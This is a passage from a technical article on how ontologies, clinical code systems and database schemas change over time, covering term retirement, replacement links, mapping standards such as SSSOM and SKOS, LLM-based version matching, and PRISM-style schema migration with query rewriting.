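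4. They should keep the written definition, so that people can still interpret old records.
5. They should name a replacement or some candidates, and they may record a reason.
6. They should announce the change before making it.

The OBO Foundry's *Notification of Changes* asks for at least seven days' notice before the release. A release note published with the change doesn't count, because users need time to object or to update whatever depends on the term. An older notice template from the Gene Ontology gives the reason for a proposed retirement and the number of experimental annotations it affects, and invites comments for a week.

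One of the two forms a replacement can take is `replaced_by`, which names an exact equivalent, so a program can substitute the new identifier without any other information about the record. The Cell Ontology, a vocabulary of cell types, describes such a term as one to which it is "safe to auto-migrate annotations". For example, its obsolete term "osteoprogenitor cell" (CL:0000375) was replaced by CL:0007010.

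`consider` lists terms that might be suitable, and a person has to choose between them. The Cell Ontology retired "cell by function" because any cell can be classified by its function, so the term meant no more than "cell". Its editors suggest "cell", "native cell" or "cell in vitro", depending on the case. An annotation to "cell by function" doesn't show whether the cell was in an animal or a dish, so somebody has to go back to the experiment. A program that picked a term automatically would either add a claim nobody had made or choose the most general term, "cell", and lose a distinction the researchers could have supplied.

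### A merge and a split

The sphingosine entry came from a merge. The Gene Ontology had two terms for the same enzyme activity, and its editors kept one. Under the procedure in the Gene Ontology's *Merging Ontology Terms*, last reviewed in January 2022, they removed the other term's entry and listed its identifier as an "alternative ID" in the surviving entry. Editors chose which term to keep by comparing names, definitions and positions in the hierarchy, and could also favour the older term or the one with more annotations. But *Looking up obsoleted entities*, part of the documentation for the ontology software toolkit OAK, points out that this kind of merge discards the removed term's metadata. Unless an editor has copied the old definition into the surviving entry, a curator can no longer check whether the two terms were equivalent.

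Merges could also break earlier replacement links. GO:0048126 was obsolete, with GO:0030722 as its replacement. When an editor tried to merge GO:0030722 into GO:0007312, an automated check failed because the link from GO:0048126 led to an identifier that no longer had its own entry. The editor had to redirect the link by hand.

The project has since stopped making complete merges, according to its instructions for AI agents that edit the ontology. An agent asked to merge two terms should normally retire one and name the other as its direct replacement. This is why the entry for GO:0000170 still has its old name and definition. SkillsMP, a website that catalogues instruction files for AI agents, reproduces the project's instructions in *term-obsoletion* and dates them to 31 March 2026 in *geneontology GitHub Skills*.

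The instructions also include an invented example of a split. The term "leg development" defines a leg as an appendage on which an organism walks, but lists "limb development" as an exact synonym. Because the term is ambiguous, the editors retire it and create two new ones, "limb development" for tetrapods (four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants) and "insect leg development" for insects. An annotation for a mouse gene would move to "limb development", and one for a fruit-fly gene to "insect leg development". A program could make both moves, because the gene's species is already recorded and determines which term applies.

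But the two new terms don't cover everything the old one did. Spiders also walk on legs but are neither tetrapods nor insects, so neither new term would fit an annotation about a spider. The example also gives both new terms the same placeholder identifier and puts no `consider` links on the old one, so an agent that copied it literally would produce a faulty file.

For real splits, the instructions require more care. The agent has to find every direct annotation to the term, read the publication each one cites, and quote the passage that supports its recommendation, which can be a more specific term, a broader one, or removal of the annotation. It also has to look for other ontologies that use the term. For example, the Cell Ontology and an ontology of yeast traits both refer to the Gene Ontology's "meiotic cell cycle", so their maintainers would need a warning before any major change to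 it. If the right course is unclear, the agent must leave the ontology alone and post its questions for the human editors. This division of labour is sensible, but the instructions contain no evidence of how reliably agents follow them. The OBO Foundry's *Newsletter Issue 10* (2026) lists validation and reproducibility among the challenges of using language models for this kind of work.

### SNOMED CT's links between old and new terms

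SNOMED CT has more to lose from a careless replacement, because its terms appear in patients' records. SNOMED International's *Draft Editorial Guidance* explains that old entries have to persist for legal reasons, and so that patients don't drop out of routine follow-up when a code changes. It therefore distinguishes several kinds of link from a retired entry to active ones:

| Link | What it means | What the user should do |
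|---|---|---|
| Same as | The two entries have exactly the same meaning | Nothing |
| Possibly equivalent to | The old entry was ambiguous, and each target is one of its meanings | Choose the meaning the clinician intended |
| Partially equivalent to | The old entry combined several conditions | Record all the targets |
| Replaced by | The target is close but not equivalent | Accept it or choose something better |
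| Possibly replaced by | There are several targets, none equivalent, and one suits each patient | Choose one, or find something better |
| Alternative | The target is similar enough for some purposes | Decide whether it suits the purpose |

"Replaced by" has different meanings in OBO ontologies and SNOMED CT. In an OBO ontology, `replaced_by` links an old term to an exact equivalent, but SNOMED CT uses "same as" for that and "replaced by" for a target that is not equivalent. A program that applied the OBO convention to SNOMED CT would make substitutions in patients' records that SNOMED International wants a person to review.

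Some of those substitutions would greatly change what a record means. In one example of "replaced by" in SNOMED International's *Historical Association Reference Sets*, "Normal variation in position" replaces "Evans and Lloyd-Thomas syndrome". Doctors may have good reason to stop regarding the condition as a syndrome, but an automatic replacement would turn a diagnosis into a statement that the patient was normal, and nobody reading the record could tell what the original doctor had believed. In a less dramatic example, "Disorder of posterior pituitary" replaces "Other disorder of the neurohypophysis, NEC". This removes a catch-all of the kind Cimino opposed, but the new entry also covers the specific disorders that the old one excluded.

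SNOMED International's documents sometimes conflict on what a link guarantees. According to the draft guidance, a clinician can move every record under an ambiguous entry to one of its "possibly equivalent" targets without adding or losing any meaning. But *Concept Inactivation* lets editors omit a target that has little clinical use, which leaves records with that meaning without a correct target. It also uses "partially equivalent to" for entries that meant "one or the other" for the purposes of classification, and requires the notes to include all the targets. A user who followed both instructions could record a disease that the patient never had.

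Further problems arise when a replacement is itself retired. SNOMED International's *REPLACED_BY* (2025) gives rules for combining links, of which three are:

- If A is replaced by B, and B is the same as C, then A is replaced by C.
- If A is replaced by B, and B is replaced by C, then A is replaced by C.
- If A is replaced by B, and B is possibly equivalent to C or D, then A is possibly equivalent to C or D.

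The first rule is safe because B and C have the same meaning. The second is less safe because small differences can accumulate even if each step is close enough for practical use, and the combined link doesn't show how many steps it contains. The third rule's conclusion is too strong. C and D together cover the meanings of B, but A was never equivalent to B, so they may not cover A. "Possibly replaced by" would be safer.

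One such chain occurred in DICOM, the standard for storing and exchanging medical images, which uses SNOMED codes for parts of the body. According to DICOM's *Content Mapping Resource* (2024), the standard had replaced its original code for "spine" with a second one, which SNOMED CT then retired as ambiguous. DICOM now directs both codes to a third, which means "structure of vertebral column". Making one choice for all users may be reasonable for labelling scans, but a program with no knowledge of medical imaging could not have made that choice from the word "ambiguous" alone.

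### What the automated checks miss

The OBO Foundry runs automated checks on its ontologies and publishes the results on a dashboard. The checks report an error if a retired term has the flag or the word "obsolete" but not both, still has axioms, or appears in another term's axioms. They give a milder warning if editors have put "OBSOLETE." in front of some retired definitions but not others.

The dashboard doesn't check whether a retired term has a replacement, or whether a `replaced_by` target is equivalent. Nor does it check the central requirement of Principle 19, that an active term keeps its referents. An editor could rewrite a definition so that the identifier stood for something else, and none of the checks for this principle would detect it. The OBO Foundry's *Newsletter Issue 7* (2025) reports that the working group that drafted the principle was exploring other ways to assess stability,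 such as analysing users' complaints on GitHub, where most of these projects track their work. Complaints would reveal only the changes that somebody had noticed.

A check for missing replacements would be easy to write, but its results would be hard to interpret. If a supposed disease never existed, there may be no suitable replacement for its term, and SNOMED CT's editors provide no link when they can't work out what an entry meant. Telling these cases from carelessness would require the reason for each retirement, which the Foundry makes optional. Even where a link exists, software may fail to read it because of its format. According to the Cell Ontology, its own links sometimes use the form CL:0000123 and sometimes CL_0000123, so programs have to recognise both.

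The most easily overlooked problem affects people who don't update their annotations. A retired term has no axioms, so it has no parents, and an annotation to it no longer counts towards any broader term. Unless somebody moves the annotation, a protein tagged with a retired kind of enzyme activity drops out of a general search for enzymes, and out of any published analysis that relies on that search, without an error message.

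## How are two versions matched when nobody recorded the changes?

An editor who retires a term may record its replacement, but such records are often incomplete, and a user may have only the old and new versions. Noy and Klein distinguish traced change, which comes with a log of the edits, from untraced change, where someone has to work out which new term, if any, corresponds to each old one. Retraining a neural network also produces untraced change, because it leaves no readable record of which concept became which.

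Comparing the two files can't always show what an editor did. Suppose that "Technician" appears only in the old version of a staff ontology and "Technical officer" only in the new one. The editor may have renamed the term, or may have deleted it and added an unrelated one, and either edit would produce the same two files. The old records can move to the new term only if the change was a rename.

Permanent identifiers make most of the matching easy. If both versions contain GO:0005739, a program can pair the two entries without looking at their names, as long as the editors have followed the rule that an identifier's meaning never changes. Matching tools are for cases where the identifiers have changed or are just the entries' names.

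### Matching by name and position

PROMPTDiff is an early program for comparing ontology versions. As Noy and Musen (2002) explain in *PROMPTDIFF*, it combines ten matchers, each a rule of thumb for pairing terms, and uses the results of one as input for the others. Two simple rules are enough to show how this works on a small staff ontology:

```
Old version              New version
Employee                 Employee
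  Professor                Professor
  Lecturer                 Lecturer
  Technician               Technical officer
    Lab assistant            Bench scientist
```

1. A matcher that compares labels pairs the terms with identical names: "Employee", "Professor" and "Lecturer".
2. A matcher that compares structure looks for paired terms that each have exactly one unpaired child. The two "Employee" entries qualify, so it pairs "Technician" with "Technical officer".
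3. On the next pass, "Technician" and "Technical officer" are themselves a pair, and each has one unpaired child. The same rule now pairs "Lab assistant" with "Bench scientist".
4. Another pass finds nothing new, so the program stops. It would treat any terms still unpaired as deletions or additions.

Comparing names would have missed the last two pairs, and the structural rule needed the first three to start from. When Noy and Musen tested PROMPTDiff on ontology versions from large projects, it correctly identified 96% of the matches.

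Position is good evidence here because consecutive versions of an ontology are mostly the same. It would be much weaker evidence between ontologies that two groups had built independently. Even between versions, the structural rule would pair "Technician" with "Librarian" if the editors had dropped one and added the other. The next pass would then pair their children because of that mistake.

### Recording the changes instead

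A log makes this guesswork unnecessary, but editors need a standard way to write one. The Knowledge Graph Change Language (KGCL), which *A Change Language for Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs* introduced, is a restricted form of English that programs can also read:

```
rename UBERON:0002398 from "hand" to "manus"
create exact synonym "thigh bone" for "femur"
obsolete EX:1234 with replacement EX:5678
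```

A program can apply such commands to an old version to produce the new one, or compare two versions and write the difference as commands. Older comparison tools list the axioms that differ, so when a term moves to a new parent, they show one deletion and one insertion. KGCL has a single operation for a move, which is closer to how editors think about it.

In a survey of people who build or use biomedical ontologies, 82% said it was very important to understand changes in the ontologies they used, but only 8% were satisfied with the existing ways of viewing them. Only 17% were very or extremely satisfied with how quickly editors made requested changes. To speed this up, KGCL's developers built Ontobot, a program that monitors an ontology's GitHub page for requests written in KGCL, makes the edit and submits it for a curator's approval. The request also serves as a log entry. *BioPortal*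 describes forms that write the commands for users who don't know the language.

When its developers described it, KGCL did not yet cover merges and splits, the changes that most often force someone to reinterpret old records. A file of KGCL commands may be a log of the editors' changes, or a program may have written it by comparing two versions. In the second case, the file contains the smallest set of changes that would turn one version into the other, which may not be what the editors did. Users therefore need to know where the commands came from.

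### What a good mapping records

People often publish mappings as two columns of identifiers. *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a file that pairs "limb" in an ontology of human anatomy with "limb" in an ontology that covers many species. The file doesn't show that the second term is broader, so a program could treat a record about a mouse's leg as one about a person's.

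SSSOM is a table format in which each row describes one mapping. In the 2021 draft, every row had to give the two identifiers, the relation between them and the method that produced the match, such as a person's judgement, a comparison of names or an automated reasoner. The usual relations come from SKOS, a web standard for vocabularies:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact match | People can use the terms interchangeably in a wide range of searches |
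| Close match | People can use them interchangeably in some searches |
| Broad match | The second term is broader than the first |
| Narrow match | The second term is narrower than the first |
| Related match | The terms have some unspecified connection |

Klein and Fensel's Dutch example, in which a new definition of "University" admitted professional institutes, might produce this row, laid out here vertically:

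```
subject            University
subject version    1
relation           broad match
object             University
object version     2
method             human curation
confidence         0.95
```

The version fields matter because either ontology may change again after the mapping is made. Other optional fields identify the author, the reviewer and any software involved. Curators can also record mappings they have rejected, so that users can tell a rejected pair from one that nobody has considered.

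Mapping Commons' *SSSOM Official Data Model Documentation* defines confidence as a score from 0 to 1 for the probability that a match is correct, which differs from how similar the terms are. A curator can be almost certain that two terms are only a close match, or think it 60% likely that they are an exact one. A program that converts both judgements into a single similarity score loses this distinction.

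Biologists who align classifications of species often use a stricter set of relations. If *A* and *B* are the sets of organisms that two names cover, exactly one of these is true:

| Relation | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The sets are the same | *A* = *B* |
| *B* contains all of *A* and more | *A* ⊂ *B* |
| *A* contains all of *B* and more | *A* ⊃ *B* |
| Each has members outside the other, and they share some | *A* and *B* overlap |
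| They have no members in common | *A* ∩ *B* = ∅ |

SKOS has no specific relation for overlap. The contract and payroll definitions of "employee" would overlap, for example, if the university also had people on the payroll without a contract. Calling them a "close match" would show that they are similar, but not that records can fail to transfer in either direction. The five set relations also let an expert express partial knowledge, for instance by ruling out every relation except "the same" and "*B* contains *A*".

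### How small differences add up

The relation matters most when a program combines mappings. Suppose three versions of a survey define "young adult" as someone aged 16 to 25, then 18 to 27, then 20 to 29. Each definition covers ten years and shares eight with the next, so a curator might reasonably call each consecutive pair a close match. If the file instead labels them exact matches, a program can infer that the first and last definitions are the same and move a 17-year-old's record to a category for people aged at least 20. Those two definitions share only six years, and after three more revisions of the same size, the first and latest would share none.

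SKOS guards against this by declaring exact match transitive but not close match, so a program may chain together only exact matches. According to the definition reproduced in *skos:closeMatch*, this is to avoid "compound errors" across several vocabularies. The protection depends on matches being labelled correctly. Even an exact match means only that the terms are interchangeable for a wide range of searches, so the meaning can also drift over a long chain of exact matches.

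An older mapping service at the European Bioinformatics Institute, OxO, did not have this protection. It followed cross-references, which biomedical ontologies use for exact, broader and narrower matches alike. As Harmse, Iqbal and colleagues (2025) explain in *OxO2*, the service could therefore go from a term to a broader one, then down to a narrower one, and present the first and last terms as a mapping. Hepatitis B and hepatitis C, for example, are both narrower than viral hepatitis, but they aren't equivalent. If *A* and *C* are both proper subsets of *B*, any of the five set relations could hold between *A* and *C*.

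The service's replacement, OxO2, applies SSSOM's 22 rules for deriving mappings and keeps track of the relation at each step. Harmse and colleagues illustrate this with four entries from different ontologies:

```
classic Hodgkin lymphoma (MONDO)  close match   Hodgkin lymphoma (HP)
Hodgkin lymphoma (HP)             equivalent    Hodgkin's lymphoma (DOID)
Hodgkin's lymphoma (DOID)         exact match   Hodgkin Lymphoma (NCIT)
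```

From these, OxO2 derives that classic Hodgkin lymphoma is a close match for the last entry. It can't derive an exact match because the top row is only a close match, however many exact matches follow. If the top row had used "exact match" instead, OxO2 would have equated the classic form with Hodgkin lymphoma in general, and patients with the rarer, non-classic form could have ended up under the wrong diagnosis.

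These rules ensure that a conclusion follows from the mappings people have entered, but not that those mappings are right. Harmse and colleagues imagine a curator who mistakenly enters "enlarged heart" as an exact match for "enlarged trigeminal ganglion", a swelling of a nerve cluster in the head. OxO2 would validly derive more wrong mappings from it. But the program stores an explanation for each derived mapping, so a user can trace the error back to the faulty entry. A curator therefore has to review only the mappings that people or programs have asserted, not the derived ones.

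### Combining mappings from many sources

Hoyt, Karis and Gyori (2025) assembled the largest collection of this kind with SeMRA, a program they describe in *Assembly and reasoning over semantic mappings at scale for biomedical data integration*. The collection contains 43.4 million mappings from 127 sources and covers identifiers from 445 ontologies and databases. Of these mappings, 36.8 million are labeled as exact matches in the sources, 5.5 million are imprecise cross-references, and about a million are of other types.

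SeMRA infers further mappings by reversing existing ones (if *A* is broader than *B*, then *B* is narrower than *A*), chaining them together, or replacing one relation with another. Replacing a strong relation with a weaker one is safe, but turning a cross-reference into an exact match requires outside knowledge, for instance that an ontology's editors use cross-references only for exact equivalents.

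Each mapping also gets a confidence score. If several pieces of evidence support a mapping, SeMRA computes the probability that at least one of them is correct:

*c* = 1 − (1 − *c₁*)(1 − *c₂*)…

Two sources with a confidence of 0.8 each therefore give 0.96. This is sensible if the sources are independent, but the score will be too high if one copied from the other.

For an inferred mapping, Hoyt and colleagues apply the same expression to the mappings it depends on and multiply the result by a fixed factor for the type of inference. This expression doesn't suit chains, which generally need every link to be correct. If each link independently has a 0.8 probability of being correct, the probability that all are correct is 0.64 for two links and 0.51 for three. The published expression gives 0.96 and 0.99, before the fixed factor. No single factor can correct both, so a user shouldn't treat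 the scores of chained mappings as probabilities.

The program's consistency checks are more useful. It flags any term that has exact matches with two terms in the same outside resource, since those two terms ought to mean different things. Users can also exclude impossible combinations, such as a disease mapped to a gene. Hoyt and colleagues examined clashes between two catalogues of cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories keep growing) and found that one catalogue often contained duplicate entries for the same cell line. A clash can therefore reveal a fault in an ontology as well as in a mapping. The researchers recorded some wrong matches as rejected so that later runs would not infer them again.

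Across 16 disease resources, the combined mappings reduced 377,250 entries to an estimated 275,044 distinct diseases, a fall of 27%. For protein complexes, the fall was 50%. Both figures are rough because missing mappings leave duplicates in the count and false ones merge entries that are distinct. SeMRA is better suited to connecting different resources than to tracking one resource over time, because it doesn't yet handle links from retired terms to their replacements, and splits and merges need extra work before it can make consistent mappings.

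### Language models as matchers

A language model can recognise that two differently worded terms mean the same thing, which older matchers had to infer from spelling and position. Qiang (2026), in *Ontology Interoperability*, gives an example from two sensor ontologies. Matching "Sensor" with "Sensor" is trivial, but a matcher should also match "isHostedBy" with "onPlatform", and it must leave "hasProperty" unmatched because the other ontology has no direct equivalent.

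*OM4OV* tested how well such a system handles successive versions of one ontology. No suitable benchmark existed, so the researchers made one from 11 ontologies about anatomy, academic conferences and materials science. They copied each ontology and randomly assigned its terms to four groups: unchanged, updated, added and deleted. To update a term, they replaced it with an equivalent from another ontology on the same subject, so "ProgramCommitteeChair" might become "Chair_PC". By default they aimed to update a quarter of the terms, far more than in a typical release.

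The Agent-OV system accepted a match if its similarity score was at least 0.90. It found unchanged terms almost perfectly and did well on additions and deletions, but did relatively poorly on updated terms. A single overall score can hide this weakness. If 980 of 1,000 terms are unchanged and 20 are renamed, a program that finds all the unchanged terms but only five of the renamed ones still finds 98.5% of the matches.

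Agent-OV's mistakes fell into several types:

- In the old version of one ontology, "writtenBy" linked a review to its reviewer and "hasAuthor" linked a paper to its author. The update renamed them "isWrittenBy" and "writtenBy". The system matched the old "writtenBy" to the new one because the names were identical, although the new one was about papers.
- The reference answer matched "ConferenceChair" with "General_Chair", but the system could also match it with "Chair". The researchers considered that a defensible reading.
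- With a threshold of 0.90 the system matched "SubjectArea" with "Topic". With a threshold of 0.95 it treated "SubjectArea" as deleted.

These results come from llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. A stronger model might well avoid the "writtenBy" mistake by checking what each term links. But it could not determine whether "SubjectArea" and "Topic" are the same without information about what users need the mapping for.

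A more basic problem is that the test counts a term as unchanged if its name is the same in both versions, so the Dutch "University" would count as unchanged even though its definition had widened. A high score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a system can detect semantic drift.

Existing mappings to a third ontology improved the results for updated terms, mainly by helping the system find more of them. If experts have matched an old term and a new term to the same outside term, the system pairs them without further comparison. This works only if both outside mappings are exact, since two close matches could produce the same kind of error as the age categories. Qiang still recommends that experts validate the mappings such systems produce.

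### The American diagnosis codes

Even careful human mapping can't make two versions line up if they draw their distinctions differently. On 1 October 2015, American hospitals and doctors switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, the national versions of an international classification of diseases. The old system had about 14,000 diagnosis codes and the new one about 69,000. Two federal agencies, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, published maps between them called the General Equivalence Mappings, with a separate file for each direction. In an early release, the codes divided roughly as follows:

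| What the map offers for a code | From ICD-9 to ICD-10 | From ICD-10 to ICD-9 |
|---|---|---|
| One exact equivalent | 24% | 5% |
| One approximate equivalent | 49% | 83% |
| A choice of approximate equivalents | 19% | 4% |
| A combination of several codes | 5% | 7% |
| No equivalent | 3% | 1% |

The top row describes a single set of about 3,400 pairs of exactly equivalent codes, which covers a quarter of the old system's codes but only a twentieth of the new system's.

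The other rows differ by direction because ICD-10 usually records more detail. For example, one ICD-9 code covers a closed fracture of an unspecified part of the neck of the femur, near the hip. ICD-10 has separate codes for the right side, the left side and an unspecified side. From ICD-10 to ICD-9, all three map to that single code. In the other direction, the code maps to "unspecified side" because it doesn't record which hip the patient broke. A record of a right hip fracture that is translated to ICD-9 and back therefore loses the side, even though each step uses the best match available.

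Matching is also difficult when one new code combines two old ones. ICD-10 has a single code for hardened coronary arteries with unstable angina (chest pain that can precede a heart attack), where ICD-9 needed two. A program that translates the two old codes separately gets one ICD-10 code for the arteries without angina and another for the angina alone. To find the combined code, it has to check the patient's whole record. Some ICD-10 codes, such as those for patients who took less of a medicine than prescribed, have no ICD-9 counterpart.

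The right choice among several targets also depends on the purpose. A researcher looking for every possible case of a disease may want all the candidate codes, whereas a payment system needs just one. For hospital payments, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services published a separate map with one option for each new code. None of these maps shows how a doctor would have coded a particular patient under the other system. To find out, someone has to code the same records under both systems, as statisticians have done with samples of death certificates.

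## Can data and queries be moved to a new schema without loss?

Administrators who revise their own database know how the old schema corresponds to the new one, because they choose the changes themselves. If they record the changes in a form that software can read, the software can move the data and translate the old queries. Carlo Curino, Hyun Jin Moon and Carlo Zaniolo introduced PRISM, a system that works this way, in 2008. They tested it on the schema of MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. That schema had gone through 171 versions in under five years.

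### PRISM's operators

A PRISM user describes a revision as a sequence of schema modification operators, each making one small change. An operator has a perfect inverse if a second operator can always restore the previous database exactly.

| Operator | What it does | Perfect inverse? |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE TABLE | Adds an empty table | Yes: drop it |
| DROP TABLE | Deletes a table and its data | No |
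| RENAME TABLE | Changes a table's name | Yes: change it back |
| COPY TABLE | Duplicates a table | Yes: drop the copy |
| PARTITION TABLE | Divides the rows between two tables by some condition | Yes: merge them |
| MERGE TABLE | Puts the rows of two similar tables into one | No |
| DECOMPOSE TABLE | Divides the columns between two tables that share a key | Yes: join them |
| JOIN TABLE | Combines matching rows from two tables | Only if every row has a match |
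| ADD COLUMN | Adds a column with a constant or computed value | Yes: drop it |
| DROP COLUMN | Deletes a column and its values | No, unless other columns determine the values |
| RENAME COLUMN | Changes a column's name | Yes: change it back |

Decomposing a table into two is safe only if the column they share identifies each row. Suppose a university splits its staff table into one table of surnames and offices and another of surnames and phone numbers. If two employees are named Smith, joining the tables again produces four rows for Smith, one for each combination of office and phone number. A join can also lose rows. Joining employees to departments drops anyone who has no department, and splitting the result doesn't recover the missing employees.

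A revision loses nothing if every operator in it has a perfect inverse. Some revisions that fail this test also lose nothing. For example, copying a table and then dropping the original only renames it.

### MediaWiki from version 41 to version 42

Between these two versions, MediaWiki's developers reorganised the tables that hold Wikipedia's articles. Version 41 kept the current text of each article in `cur` and all earlier texts in `old`. With most of the columns left out and some invented rows, it looked like this:

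```
cur   cid  title    author  text
      7    Botany   Ana     Botany, draft 3
      8    Zoology  Ben     Zoology, draft 1

old   oid  title    author  text
      1    Botany   Ben     Botany, draft 1
      2    Botany   Ana     Botany, draft 2
```

Whenever somebody edited an article, the software had to copy its whole text from `cur` to `old` before overwriting it. Version 42 has separate tables for articles, edits and texts:

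```
page      pid  title    latest
          7    Botany   3
          8    Zoology  4

revision  rid  pageid  author
          1    7       Ben
          2    7       Ana
          3    7       Ana
          4    8       Ben

text      tid  text
          1    Botany, draft 1
          2    Botany, draft 2
          3    Botany, draft 3
          4    Zoology, draft 1
```

An edit now adds one row to `revision` and one to `text`, then changes the number in `latest`. The older texts stay where they are.

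A program that displays the botany article might contain this query:

```
SELECT cur.text
FROM cur
WHERE cur.title = 'Botany';
```

Version 42 has no table named `cur`, so the query fails. The equivalent query for the new schema has to find the article, then its latest revision, then the text:

```
SELECT text.text
FROM page
JOIN revision ON revision.rid = page.latest
JOIN text     ON text.tid = revision.rid
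WHERE page.title = 'Botany';
```

Each query returns "Botany, draft 3" on its own version of the database.

The administrator could instead leave the program alone and define `cur` as a view, a virtual table that the database computes from other tables:

```
CREATE VIEW cur AS
SELECT page.pid AS cid, page.title, revision.author, text.text
FROM page
JOIN revision ON revision.rid = page.latest
JOIN text     ON text.tid = revision.rid;
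```

The old query then works unchanged, because the database substitutes the view's definition whenever a program mentions `cur`. A view is convenient when nobody can change the old programs. Rewriting each query separately can make it faster, because a query for titles alone needs only `page`, while the view combines three tables.

All four drafts end up in the same tables, so the migration has to merge `cur` and `old`. A plain merge would lose each row's provenance, which here means the table it came from. Nobody could then tell from the merged table which botany draft was the current one. The administrator can prevent this by adding a column before the merge:

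```
ADD COLUMN is_current AS true INTO cur
ADD COLUMN is_current AS false INTO old
MERGE TABLE cur, old INTO drafts
```

With the extra column `is_current`, the merge can be reversed by partitioning `drafts` on that column. The column is unnecessary if the database can compute it from other data. MediaWiki also stores the time of each edit, so a program could identify the newest draft of each article as the one from `cur`, as long as no article has two edits with the same time. In version 42, `latest` identifies the current draft without relying on edit times.

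### Quasi-inverses

Many revisions have no perfect inverse, but old queries still need some way to get from the new tables back to the old ones. Let *f* be the migration, which turns an old database *I* into a new one, and let *g* be a rule for going back. The rule is a perfect inverse if, for every *I*,

*g*(*f*(*I*)) = *I*.

Ronald Fagin and colleagues proposed a weaker condition in 2007. For migrations like PRISM's, which produce exactly one result, the condition amounts to

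*f*(*g*(*f*(*I*))) = *f*(*I*).

A quasi-inverse is a rule for reconstructing the old database from the new one. The reconstructed database may differ from the original, but migrating it again must give the same new database. For instance, if the migration deleted a column of office numbers, a quasi-inverse can put back an empty column, because deleting that column again gives the same new table. Old queries for names still work, but those for office numbers return blanks.

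A migration can have several quasi-inverses that give different answers to the same query. After a plain merge of `cur` and `old`, one quasi-inverse puts every draft in `cur`, and the old query returns three botany texts. Another puts every draft in `old`, and the query returns nothing. Both satisfy the equation, since merging the tables again gives the same result. PRISM therefore has the administrator choose between them once, when the schema changes, and applies that choice to every later query.

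### Rewriting a query by chase and backchase

PRISM translates each operator into logical rules that connect the old and new tables. It then rewrites queries with the chase and backchase, a method from database theory that adds every condition the rules imply and then removes the redundant ones.

Suppose an administrator decomposes the table `employee(id, name, office)` into `person(id, name)` and `location(id, office)`. This gives two rules:

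```
employee(i, n, o)                 →  person(i, n) and location(i, o)
person(i, n) and location(i, o)   →  employee(i, n, o)
```

An old query finds the names of everyone in office 12. In the same notation, it returns every *n* for which `employee(i, n, 12)` holds for some *i*. PRISM can rewrite it as follows:

1. The chase applies the top rule and adds its conclusions to the query, which becomes `employee(i, n, 12)` and `person(i, n)` and `location(i, 12)`. The answers stay the same, because the new conditions hold whenever the original one does.
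2. The backchase tries removing `employee(i, n, 12)`. The bottom rule can derive that condition from the other two, so removing it is safe.
3. The backchase tries removing `location(i, 12)` as well. That would leave only `person(i, n)`, which returns everybody's name. No rule can derive the missing condition, so it has to stay.

The result mentions only new tables:

```
SELECT person.name
FROM person JOIN location ON person.id = location.id
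WHERE location.office = 12;
```

Constraints in the database can simplify the rewritten query. An old query for the names of all employees would become `person(i, n)` and `location(i, o)`, since a row of the old table needed both parts. But if a constraint guarantees that every person has a location, the backchase can remove `location(i, o)`, and the query reads one table instead of two. The backchase can be slow, because a query with *n* conditions has 2^*n* subsets of conditions, and in the worst case it may have to examine a large share of them.

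### How many Wikipedia queries survived

Curino and colleagues took 66 common query templates that programmers had written for version 28 of the MediaWiki schema and tested them on every later version up to 171. A template is a query with blanks for details such as an article's title.

In the worst case, 16% of the 66 templates still worked unchanged. PRISM's automatic rewriting raised that to 74%, and rewriting by hand raised it to 84%. The rest failed even when rewritten by hand, most likely because the new schema no longer held the information they needed.

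PRISM also handled 97.2% of the steps between versions without manual work. This is much higher than 74% because most steps were easy. A query from version 28 has to survive all 143 steps to version 171, so a few difficult ones can break a quarter of the templates. The success rate for a typical step therefore overstates how well the system preserves queries that have to last for years.

The number of tables changed is also a poor guide to how many queries a schema change will affect. In one step, the developers changed only 2 of the 24 tables, but this affected more than 70% of the query templates. A wiki reads the tables that hold its articles almost every time somebody opens a page, so most of its queries depend on very few tables.

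These results come from a single schema, and the templates only read data. A later version of the system, PRISM++, also rewrites old commands that change data and handles changes to constraints. Its developers assembled the schema histories of 15 scientific databases and web systems, with almost 2,000 steps. Some old commands have to fail no matter how well the software translates them. For example, if the new schema requires every employee to have a department, an old program can't add an employee without one.

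### Data forward, queries back

PRISM moves data forward along the mapping, from the old schema to the new one. To answer an old query, it translates the new database back into the old layout and runs the query on the result. This is a pullback, and the view `cur` is an example. An objective that refers to an old world model could in principle use a pullback too, if somebody could translate new states back into old ones.

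Spivak (2010), in *Functorial Data Migration*, describes both directions with category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them. He treats a schema as a network whose points are tables and whose arrows are columns, each leading from one table to another. The designer can also declare that two paths always lead to the same place. In one of his examples, going from an employee to their manager and then to the manager's department must give the same department as going there directly from the employee.

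A mapping *F* from an old schema *C* to a new schema *D* sends each table to a table and each column to a path of columns, and it must preserve these declarations. It can't send "manager" to "mentor" if the new schema allows mentors to work in other departments. The declarations therefore rule out some mappings that match columns by resemblance alone.

A database *J* on the new schema assigns a set of rows to every new table. *Algebraic Data Integration* (2015) writes its pullback as a composition:

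Δ_*F*(*J*) = *J* ∘ *F*.

*F* matches each old table to a new one, and *J* gives the rows, so filling the old table involves no guessing. Pullbacks also combine across versions. If *G* maps the new schema to a still newer one, the software can convert a database *K* on the newest schema directly to the original schema as *K* ∘ *G* ∘ *F*, without building the intermediate database.

Moving data forward is harder, because the old data may not determine what belongs in the new tables. Spivak's main example has two old tables, one with Social Security numbers and one with salaries:

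| T1: number | First | Last |
|---|---|---|
| 115-234 | Bob | Smith |
| 122-988 | Sue | Smith |
| 198-877 | Alice | Jones |

| T2: first | Last | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Jones | $100 |
| Sam | Miller | $150 |
| Sue | Smith | $300 |
| Carl | Pratt | $200 |

The new schema has a single table, T, with all four columns, and the mapping sends both T1 and T2 to it. Pulling back a filled-in T splits its columns between T1 and T2. Two standard methods move data forward, from T1 and T2 into T, but neither gives an ideal result.

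The right pushforward, Π, joins the tables. It keeps only Sue Smith and Alice Jones, the two people who appear in both, and their rows are complete. The left pushforward, Σ, keeps all seven rows and puts a placeholder wherever a value is missing:

| Number | First | Last | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115-234 | Bob | Smith | *s₁* |
| 122-988 | Sue | Smith | *s₂* |
| 198-877 | Alice | Jones | *s₃* |
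| *n₁* | Alice | Jones | $100 |
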